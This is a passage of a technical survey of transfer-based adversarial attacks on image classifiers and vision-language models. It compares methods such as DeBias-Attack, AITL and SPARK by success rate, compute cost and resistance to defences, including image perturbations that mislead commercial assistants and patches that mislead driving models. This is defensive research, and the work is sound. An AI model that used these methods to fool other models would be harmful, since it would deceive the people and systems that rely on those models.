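In the ablation, most of the gain comes from the filter. On CIFAR-10, mean ASR was 27.3 percent with plain averaging, 39.8 with the weights alone, 42.4 with the filter alone and 44.8 with both, so the weights add only 2.4 points once the filter is in place. Chen and colleagues report a total gain of 22.4 points, but their rates differ by 17.5. They also chose β and the filter's threshold to maximize average success on the black-box targets, which an attacker facing a hidden target can't do.

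### Correcting for surrogate-specific bias

Weighting can't help an attacker who has only one surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* describes DeBias-Attack, which tries to identify the part of a single surrogate's gradient that is specific to that model and removes it.

The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers computed perturbations on images with almost no content, either random noise or the average of all images in a dataset, and added them to real photographs. These perturbations fooled the surrogate, a CLIP model, about as reliably as ordinary ones. They transferred fairly well to another CLIP model but poorly to models of a different design. Since the original images had so little content, the researchers concluded that the perturbations mostly reflected the surrogate.

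DeBias-Attack keeps three perturbations and updates them together:

1. The main perturbation attacks the real image, by making it match its caption less well.
2. The reference perturbation does the same on the dataset's average image plus faint noise, which changes at every step. An extra loss term keeps it from copying the main perturbation.
3. The attack adds each of them to the real image and computes two gradients, m for the main perturbation and r for the reference.
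4. It subtracts from m most of the part that points along r: d = m − β · c · r, where c = max(m · r, 0) / ‖r‖².
5. It adds d to the gradient of the final perturbation, takes a sign step and clips to 8/255.

For example, if two pixel values have m = (0.6, 0.2) and r = (0.8, 0.8), then c is 0.5, and β = 0.9 gives the corrected direction d = (0.24, −0.16). If the final perturbation's own gradient is (0.5, 0.1), adding it to d gives (0.74, −0.06), so the attack lowers the second value. Without the correction, it would have raised both.

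The four models in the main tests match images with captions. ALBEF and TCL let image and text interact inside the network, while the two CLIP models, one convolutional and one a transformer, encode them separately. Each model served in turn as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if the model ranked the correct match first before the attack but not after it. All figures below are for finding the caption for a given image.

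| Surrogate and target | Best rival attack | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to CLIP (transformer) | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| CLIP (transformer) to ALBEF | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| CLIP (convolutional) to TCL | 36.1% | 59.1% |
| TCL to ALBEF | 98.7% | 93.4% |

DeBias-Attack gains most when attacks transfer from CLIP to the other design. Between the two related models, it does worse than its best rival from TCL to ALBEF but slightly better from ALBEF to TCL (97.7 against 96.3 percent). A derivation in the paper's appendix suggests that the correction can hurt because, to a first approximation, subtracting r raises the target's loss only if the target's gradient points against r. If the target shares the surrogate's bias, the correction removes something useful to the attack.

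Varying the correction strength β, with ALBEF as the surrogate, shows the same trade:

| β | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

The correction adds 13 points on one CLIP model and 12 on the other, and lowers the result on TCL by about one. But the peak at 0.9 is narrow, and the researchers found it by testing on the targets themselves. At 0.8 the attack only ties with its best rival on both CLIP models in this task, though it keeps a clear lead in the reverse task of finding the image for a caption. The same setting gives 91.9 percent on TCL here but 97.7 percent in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

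Using a reference image matters more than which one is used. Against the CLIP transformer, replacing the average image with a plain grey image with faint noise lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, and leaving out the noise lowered it by 4.2. Even the grey image without noise was 9 points better than no correction. The attack also replaces one word of each caption, so its success rates don't come from the image perturbation alone. Removing the image changes lowered success most on ALBEF and TCL, while on the CLIP models the text and image changes contributed more evenly.

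The researchers then compared DeBias-Attack with an earlier attack, SA-AET, by giving images made on ALBEF to models that write descriptions. DeBias-Attack raised the success rate from 58.7 to 67.5 percent on GPT-4o and from 52.7 to 67.7 percent on Claude 3.5. An attack counted as successful if the description matched the image less well than the average description of an unaltered image did. About half of the unaltered images would probably meet that standard too, so the rates overstate the damage. The image-by-image comparison is more useful. Excluding ties, DeBias-Attack produced the worse match on 62 percent of images for GPT-4o and 67 percent for Claude 3.5.

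### Adversarially trained surrogates

Chen and colleagues also tried AdaEA on three adversarially trained targets, where its success rate never exceeded 2.5 percent with any base attack. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but they treat them as success rates in the text.) All the surrogates were normally trained models, and experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that this was much of the reason for the low success rates.

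Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image that run from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The surrogates were small models from four families: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. The eight targets were larger networks, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, tested on 2,000 ImageNet images. The accuracies under attack, cited earlier, mean more beside the accuracy without one:

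| Targets | No attack | Standard surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |

Switching from standard to adversarially trained surrogates increased the accuracy drop on adversarially trained targets from 16 to 51 points, but on standard targets only from 45 to 51. The surrogate's architecture mattered more for standard targets. Attacks from the standard EfficientNet-B0 left them with 22.8 percent accuracy on average, compared with 23.6 to 34.9 percent for attacks from adversarially trained versions of the other three surrogates.

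A standard surrogate also worked better than an adversarially trained one when the target was a standard model from the same family. Standard DenseNet-121 cut DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5 percent, against 12.0 percent for the adversarially trained version, and the EfficientNet and transformer pairs followed the same pattern. Awad and colleagues recommend adversarially trained surrogates when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. An attacker who also doesn't know how the target was trained could use both kinds. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that combines standard, weakly robust and robust models.

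Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, so even their robust targets were fairly weak. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 left none of them with more than 13 percent accuracy. The low success rate in *RobustBlack*, even with a robust surrogate, suggests that stronger defences may behave differently.

### Ranking surrogates: three driving models

An attacker choosing a surrogate needs to measure how well each candidate's perturbations transfer, and the choice of measure can change which candidate looks best. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) compares Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three vision-language models that recommend driving actions. In a simulator, the researchers put adversarial patches on a bus shelter near a crosswalk and on a motorway billboard,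 without limiting how much each pixel could change. They designed each patch by querying one model about 6,000 times, then tested it on the other two, with five runs per scenario.

They report a transfer rate, which divides a patch's success on the target by its success on the model it was made for. At the crosswalk it ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. A patch that works poorly on its own model gets a better transfer rate for the same success elsewhere, so the ranking can mislead:

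| Patch made on | Success on its own model | Mean success on the other two | Reported mean transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 60.2% | 0.79 |
| OmniDrive | 84.4% | 65.1% | 0.77 |
| LeapVAD | 71.7% | 68.7% | 0.88 |

Dolphins has a higher transfer rate than OmniDrive as a surrogate, but OmniDrive's patches fooled other models more often. Transfer rate and success rate also rank the targets differently. Fernandez and colleagues call Dolphins the most exposed to patches from other models, but on average those patches succeeded less often on Dolphins than on the other two targets, by about 2 points. One printed transfer rate, 0.85, doesn't match their formula. LeapVAD's patch succeeded on OmniDrive 72.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than on LeapVAD itself, so the rate should be 1.01.

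Fernandez and colleagues also optimised a universal patch on all three models at once. It succeeded 65.9 percent of the time on average, hardly more than the 64.7 percent for patches made on one model and tried on another. Including the target among the surrogates therefore helped little, though five runs per scenario are too few to distinguish rates this close. The researchers attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, but the highest transfer rate was from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, which they place in different encoder groups.

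### What the attacker is assumed to know

Most of these tests hide the target's weights but give the attacker a good deal of information about its training. Chen and colleagues trained their surrogates and targets on the same datasets, and all 72 of Awad and colleagues' models were trained on ImageNet. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues that such knowledge breaks the black-box assumption. It lists 18 earlier attacks and finds that the surrogates and targets nearly always shared both training data and class labels.

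To measure the effect, the researchers collected about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on small sets of classes. They trained a generator network to produce perturbations that fooled these surrogates, then tested the perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers. They repeated the test with surrogates trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, like the targets.

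| Surrogates | Accuracy drop, own data and 24 classes | Accuracy drop, ImageNet data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Shared knowledge inflated the attack's measured effect by 4 to 14 points, but most of the effect remained without it. Much cruder surrogates weakened the attack far more. Three models that could only distinguish one class from all others caused a drop of 33.6 points, and a single such model caused a drop of 20.5.

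The comparison changes the training data and the number of classes together, so it doesn't show which matters more. It also relies on some prior knowledge, because the researchers attacked images from six classes that both the surrogates and the targets could recognise, and 15 of the surrogates' 25 classes were also ImageNet classes. They tested perturbation generators, so the loss might be larger or smaller for attacks that optimise each image separately.

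The size of the effect is unknown for AdaEA and the robust surrogates because nobody repeated those tests with surrogates trained on other data. A method might keep its lead over plain averaging even if both attacks became weaker, but the lead might also depend on how closely the surrogates resemble the target. DeBias-Attack also uses information about the test data. Its reference image is the dataset's average, and it builds its similarity measure from 40 percent of the dataset's captions. The average image seems unnecessary, since a grey one worked nearly as well.

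### A separate budget for each target model

All these attacks adapt the direction of the perturbation, but none of the five studies sets a separate budget for each target model. AdaEA and DeBias-Attack use 8/255 for every target, Awad and colleagues use 16/255, and Fernandez and colleagues use patches with no such limit. Jalwana and colleagues also vary the surrogates but not the budget.

The results of Awad and colleagues suggest that adapting the budget to the target could matter. With the standard EfficientNet-B0 as surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 cut MobileNetV3's accuracy from 73 to 5 percent, but EfficientNetV2-L's only from 84 to 39 percent. A smaller perturbation would probably have been enough against MobileNetV3, while EfficientNetV2-L would have needed a larger one.

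The geometry-aware attack comes closest to setting a budget for each target. It raises each image's budget until the perturbed image fools a validation model. An attacker could adapt it to the target by choosing validation models that resemble the target, such as a robust model for a target that is likely to be robust. When the attacker can query the target, HORNET adapts the budget directly, so the same image can get a different budget on each model.

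Without queries, the attacker would need to predict how a hidden model's error rate rises with ε. The driving models are an example of how easily a vulnerability ranking can change with the measure used. A fair test would compare the per-target budgets with a uniform budget of the same average size, because an attack will fool harder targets more often simply by giving them a larger budget.

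## Cost, tuned baselines and defences

A comparison of two attacks with the same perturbation budget is unfair if one computes ten times as many gradients. The extra gradients alone would usually let that attack fool more models, whether or not it adapts its perturbation.

### What adapting costs

A convenient unit of computation is one gradient, meaning a forward and a backward pass of one image through one surrogate. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Random Starts* that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass when the surrogate's weights stay fixed. One gradient therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

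The table gives the number of gradients in each published procedure divided by the number for the simpler attack it extends, assuming that both take the same number of steps. AITL, which chooses image transformations, and SPARK, which supplies a starting perturbation, also need a network trained beforehand.

| Attack | What it changes | Gradients, relative to the simpler attack | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
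| Texture-based limits | Cap on each pixel | 1× | A simple filter |
| SAGA | Order of the regions | 1× | One description by an open vision-language model |
| AITL | Image transformations | 1× | Training a small network |
| SPARK | Starting perturbation | about 1.01× | Training a generator |
| Importance map | Search within the limits | 1.02× | More forward passes |
| Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) | Cap on each pixel | about 1.03× | One caption |
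| Attack fitted to the target's image processing | Resizing during the attack | 2× | 10 to 50 dollars of queries per target |
| AdaEA with four surrogates | Weight of each surrogate | about 3.5× | None |
| DeBias-Attack | Direction of each step | about 4× | None |
| Geometry-aware attack, five rounds | Limit for each image | 1× to 5× | A check on the validation models after each round |
| Everywhere attack | Blocks of the image | 10× | None |
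| HORNET | Limit for each image | up to 20× | One query to the target per run |

With four surrogates, AdaEA needs 28 forward and backward passes per step, while a plain average needs 8. Both methods use four forward and four backward passes to get the surrogates' gradients. AdaEA then needs 16 more forward passes to test the four trial images on all four surrogates, and four more backward passes for the weighted combination.

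Maps add almost no computation. GDA computes one map for the caption and one for each noun phrase, so a caption with two phrases adds three gradients to the attack's 100. Searching for a separate limit for each image takes several times more computation, because each new limit needs another run of the attack. HORNET's results level off after five to seven runs, so an attacker could stop well before 20 runs.

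An attack can also use less compute by calculating gradients through only part of the model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the vision encoder, which holds 18 percent of the parameters in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model. Making one adversarial image took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. Attacking only the encoder also reduced memory use on two models from 44–47 percent of the 80 GB card to 13–16 percent.

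These timings can't be placed on the table's scale, because they come from one setup and the two attacks pursue different losses. They also concern white-box attacks, and Zini and colleagues leave transfer to future work. But the time saving applies equally to uniform and adaptive attacks. In the 20 minutes the whole-model attack took, an attacker could run the encoder attack about twelve times, enough for a five-round search for each image's limit.

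### AITL: choosing transformations for each image

Random resizing, cropping and similar changes help perturbations transfer, but most attacks apply the same kinds of change to every image. In *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) trained a network called the Adaptive Image Transformation Learner (AITL) to choose the changes for each image.

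For each training image, AITL's training procedure randomly draws four transformations from a list of 20, including rotation, cropping, darkening and mixing in another picture. It uses them in a ten-step attack on a small surrogate model and records the fraction of ten other models that the resulting image fools. AITL learns to predict that fraction from the image and the combination of transformations.

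Attacking a new image then takes four stages:

1. Draw a random combination of four transformations.
2. Convert it to a list of numbers. A gradient can't lead from "rotate" to "crop", but it can change numbers.
3. Take one gradient step on those numbers to raise the predicted success, and convert the result back into four transformations.
4. Repeat this with five random starts, then run an ordinary attack that averages its gradient over the five combinations at every step.

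AITL runs only once, before the attack begins. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, a maximum pixel change of 16/255, ten attack steps and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table averages the published success rates over six undefended models and 11 defended ones.

| Transformations | Gradients per step | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, momentum only | 1 | 43.4% | 17.6% |
| Same four kinds for every image | 5 | 81.5% | 45.1% |
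| Random combinations | 5 | 86.0% | 44.8% |
| Chosen by AITL | 5 | 92.8% | 61.0% |

Random combinations achieve 40 percent of AITL's gain over the fixed set on undefended models, so much of the benefit there comes from variety. They achieve none of the gain on defended models, so AITL's 16-point lead there must come from what the network has learned. The random version was a fairly strong baseline, because Yuan and colleagues let it draw only from the 12 transformations that seemed most useful based on AITL's choices.

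The results don't show that the transformations need to be chosen separately for each image. AITL may mainly have learned which combinations work well in general. It picked one transformation, which divides all pixel values by a constant, more often than any other. Applying AITL's most frequent combination to every image would test whether choosing per image helps, but no baseline in the main tables does this.

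Training takes little compute by the standards of this field. If each of the 1,000 training images gets one new combination in each of the ten passes, the procedure runs 10,000 short attacks. These require 100,000 gradient computations on a small network and 100,000 forward passes across the ten other models. Attacking the 1,000 test images takes 50,000 gradient computations on a larger network.

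### Spending the same computation without adapting

An attacker could instead use more computation on an ordinary attack by taking more steps, averaging over more transformations or adding surrogates. Several studies happen to include comparisons with such attacks.

| Attack and targets | What changed | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine transfer attacks, undefended ResNet-50 | Five times the steps | 5× | 91.3% → 95.0% |
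| Same attacks, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Five times the steps | 5× | 12.8% → 14.5% |
| PRAF-Attack, six vision-language models | 600 steps instead of 300 | 2× | 61.6% → 66.8% |
| AITL, 11 defended classifiers | 15 combinations per step instead of 5 | 3× | 61.0% → 71.3% |
| Fixed transformations, same classifiers | Four surrogates instead of one | about 4× | 45.1% → 78.7% |
| PRAF-Attack, six vision-language models | Five encoders instead of three | 15.7× | 61.6% → 72.6% |

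The first two rows average the figures in *RobustBlack*, the PRAF-Attack rows come from Shahgir and colleagues, and the rest from Yuan and colleagues.

Extra surrogates helped most. Using four instead of one raised the success of the fixed transformations by 34 points, twice what AITL added. Part of that gain comes from the surrogates' resemblance to the targets, because the four include undefended versions of two of the defended targets. Resemblance may also matter in the five-encoder test, where one of the new encoders comes from InternVL3 and the largest gain was on the related InternVL3.5.

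However, adding encoders can require much more computation. Computation rose nearly sixteenfold with the set of five because one of its encoders is much larger than the original three. More steps bring smaller gains, especially against a robust model, where the surrogate's gradients mostly point in the wrong direction and following them for longer doesn't correct this.

Adaptation can also help when combined with extra computation. AITL's lead over fixed transformations on defended models shrank from 15.9 points with one surrogate to 5.9 points with four, but success rates were already much higher with four. The lead equalled 29 percent of the images that still resisted the fixed transformations with one surrogate, and 28 percent with four.

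With one surrogate, the VT-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 11.0 percent of images. In a second write-up of the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the VT-Attack reached 64.3 percent with three CLIP encoders and random resizing, and GDA's lead over it rose from 5.6 to 15.7 points. This stronger setting takes at most three times as many operations, because the two added encoders are smaller than the first. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, GDA led by 66.8 to 58.5 percent in that setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GDA complements the generic methods. These results support that conclusion, though the lead reflects GDA's new loss as well as its map.

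### Learned starting points

Attacks on vision-language models usually start from random noise and take hundreds of steps. Shahgir and colleagues measured the computation used by three targeted attacks, each run for 300 steps with three encoders. PRAF-Attack used 57.0 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) per image, and MPCAttack, which combines features from different kinds of encoder, used 56.1. M-Attack-V2 used 1,366 because it averages over many crops and extra target images, but it succeeded less often than PRAF-Attack.

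They trained a generator, SPARK, to supply a better start. It receives the source image, the encoders' features of the target image and the current perturbation, and outputs a correction. The same network runs four times, each time improving on its previous output. Its raw output h becomes the perturbation through

δ = ε · tanh(h),

and since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result can't exceed the peak limit. The generator learned from 50,400 pairs of images to make the source resemble the target in the encoders' features. An existing attack then starts from SPARK's perturbation and proceeds as usual.

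The tests used six open vision-language models and a peak perturbation limit of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the perturbed and target images at 0.5 or higher.

| Attack, 300 steps | ImageNet, classes seen in training: random → SPARK start | ImageNet, unseen classes | ObjectNet, a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% → 65.8% | 49.7% → 64.5% | 30.7% → 45.4% |
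| MPCAttack | 48.5% → 59.9% | 44.7% → 57.8% | 31.6% → 40.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 61.6% → 69.0% | 58.8% → 66.6% | 43.0% → 52.0% |
| SPARK alone, no further steps | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |

SPARK alone loses most of its strength on unfamiliar images, but it is still a useful starting point for attacking them. Starting from SPARK, PRAF-Attack reached 63.4 percent after 50 steps, slightly more than after 300 steps from random noise. This cut the computation by 83 percent, from 57.0 to about 9.9 TFLOPs.

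The start also helped when PRAF-Attack used the five encoders, although SPARK had trained on only three. Over 3,000 image pairs, the attack success rate rose from 26.2 to 30.6 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 59.9 to 63.9 percent on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 38.5 to 44.6 percent on Gemini 4 Argon.

SPARK adapts the attack's starting point to the images but uses the same perturbation limit for all of them, and combining it with a separate limit for each image would be difficult. When perturbations from a generator trained at 16/255 were shrunk or clipped to fit 8/255, they succeeded at most 5.3 percent of the time, while a generator trained at 8/255 reached 22.1 percent. An attacker who tries limits of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 would therefore need four generators, or one trained to handle any limit.

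### A worked example: gain per unit of computation

Training SPARK took about 13.1 million TFLOPs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many images it is used on. We can compare three ways to improve PRAF-Attack from a starting point of three encoders and 300 steps, which uses 57.0 TFLOPs and has a 61.6 percent success rate.

| Change | Extra TFLOPs per image | Extra points of success | Points per 100 extra TFLOPs |
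|---|---|---|---|
| Double the steps | 57 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Use five encoders | 836 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| SPARK start, 1,000 images | 13,100 | 7.4 | 0.06 |
| SPARK start, 162,000 images | 81 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| SPARK start, 1 million images | 13.5 | 7.4 | 55 |

Spread over one million images, training the generator takes 13.1 TFLOPs per image, and running it adds 0.4. Dividing 7.4 points by the total of 13.5 TFLOPs gives 0.55 points per TFLOP. With fewer than about 162,000 images, doubling the steps gives more success per operation than the generator does. An attacker who reuses someone else's trained generator needs only the 0.4 TFLOPs per image.

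The example assumes that:

- cost grows in proportion to the number of steps;
- a single training run was enough, with no failed attempts;
- the success rates for ImageNet classes seen in training apply to all the images;
- every point of success is equally valuable, although points become harder to gain as the success rate rises.

Shahgir and colleagues report a much earlier break-even point of about 22,000 images, because they count the operations saved in the more compute-intensive five-encoder attack. In that attack, 100 steps from SPARK's starting point roughly match 300 from random noise, which saves 595 TFLOPs per image. By the same method, the three-encoder attack with 50 steps would need about 278,000 images to save as many operations as the training used.

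### Baselines that run too briefly

If a rival attack stops before its success rate levels off, part of a new method's apparent gain comes from stopping the rival too early and would disappear if both attacks ran for longer.

*RobustBlack*, for example, reports a 99.7 percent success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 for LGV, an attack that first collects many variants of the surrogate's weights. TI-FGSM, which favours perturbations that still work when the image shifts, reached 83.5 percent. With five times as many steps, TI-FGSM rose to 93.5 percent, while LGV had almost no room to improve. The extra steps alone cut the gap from 16 points to 6.5.

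SPARK's advantage shrinks in the same way. Shahgir and colleagues report that it raised PRAF-Attack's success by 8.1 points at 300 steps but by only 3.1 at 600, averaged over the six open models and all three test sets. The gain at 600 steps is still statistically significant on four of the six models. For the five-encoder attack, the average gain on the ImageNet classes seen in training fell from 3.7 to 2.9 points when a more lenient language model judged success. The original judge had counted more of the baseline's descriptions as failures, which left more room for improvement.

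The choice of baseline matters as much to a comparison as the baseline's settings. In Zhang and colleagues' table, GDA scores 55.4 percent on LLaVA, nearly 38 points above one baseline but only 9.4 points above VT-Attack. The weaker baseline was designed for image classifiers, so its poor result is little evidence of how attacks built for vision-language models perform.

Simple errors can have the same effect. In the four-surrogate test by Yuan and colleagues, the fixed transformations have the same success rates on two undefended networks, 88.1 and 90.0 percent, as the weaker attack in the row above. The printed figures give AITL an average lead of 6 points on undefended networks, but the text reports 1.44 points. Someone probably copied the two values from the wrong row, and the smaller lead is more believable.

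Tuning can also favour the new attack. The AdaEA, SAGA and DeBias-Attack papers chose settings by their success on the target models, and a baseline run with its published defaults doesn't get that advantage. It is fairer to tune both attacks on models that aren't in the final test.

*AttackBench* controlled for run length by giving every white-box attack the same 2,000 forward and backward passes. A similar rule for transfer attacks would also have to fix the set of surrogates. Otherwise, an attack could use extra models to choose its settings or budgets, as the geometry-aware attack did with its validation models, while the uniform attack had none.

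### Compression, denoising and other older defences

AITL has the broadest test of an adaptive attack against defences. The table compares it with the same two versions of the attack, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The defended models are built on different networks, so comparing the rows doesn't show which defence is stronger.

| Defence | Same four kinds for every image | Random combinations | AITL |
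|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 73.0% | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 65.5% | 69.6% | 83.2% |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 33.1% | 29.2% | 50.4% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 39.0% | 36.3% | 51.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 28.5% | 26.4% | 46.9% |
| Early adversarial training, mean of three models | 41.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Randomized smoothing | 32.8% | 29.6% | 39.5% |

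AITL beats the fixed transformations against every defence in the table, by 7 to 19 points. The gain is smallest against randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. JPEG compression barely hinders any of the three versions. AITL, which has already averaged over many resized copies, still fools the random resizing defence on nearly half the images, a useful result for defenders considering varying the image processing.

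However, these tests allowed a peak limit of 16/255. Yuan and colleagues found that AITL led the fixed transformations on defended models by about 10 points or more at limits of 16/255 and 32/255, and by less at lower limits. The effect of defences on allocation maps is also uncertain, because compression or denoising may remove a concentrated change more or less easily than an even one. The AITL results can't settle this because AITL's perturbations have a uniform limit.

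Purification is harder to judge. HORNET had high success against a purified classifier, but its limit on the peak perturbation was very loose, so this result doesn't show that a small perturbation survives purification.

### Modern adversarial training

Adversarially trained models are much harder to attack, and the geometry-aware attack and AdaEA had little success against most of the ones they were tested on. *RobustBlack* indicates why a better adaptation rule might not help much.

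It tested nine transfer attacks at 4/255, with an ordinary surrogate. Eight of them fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on more than 40 percent of images, and LGV reached 90 percent. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, all nine stayed below 3 percent. The nine included random resizing and Admix, which mixes in other pictures. AITL can choose both of these transformations. An attack with access to the robust network's internals fooled it about 44 percent of the time, so effective perturbations existed, but the attacks using the surrogate's gradients rarely found them.

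The earlier comparison of step counts shows higher success rates against the same robust network, almost certainly because it used a perturbation limit of 16/255. Even at that limit, five times the computation raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

BASES, one of the tested attacks, uses the target's responses to adjust the weights of ten surrogates. It fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.1 percent of images and the robust ResNet-50 on 2.8 percent, so finding the best weights didn't help against the robust model when all ten surrogates were ordinary models. Adding robust surrogates raised its success on Swin-L, the strongest single network tested, from 1.3 percent to roughly 12.5 percent.

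Robust surrogates had the opposite effect on the undefended ResNet-50, where BASES fell to 17.9 percent. Across the attacks in that experiment, robust surrogates raised results by about 6 points on robust targets and lowered them by 35 on the undefended one. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust therefore risks losing far more with a robust surrogate than it could gain.

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one brings back some of the ordinary network's weakness to black-box attacks. One such combined classifier ranked second among the nine tested against strong white-box attacks, but seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than older models with only standard adversarial training. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the ordinary half, which is affected by perturbations from ordinary surrogates. An attack that adapts to ordinary models may therefore keep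 its gain against a defence that contains one, even when the defence looks strong in white-box tests.
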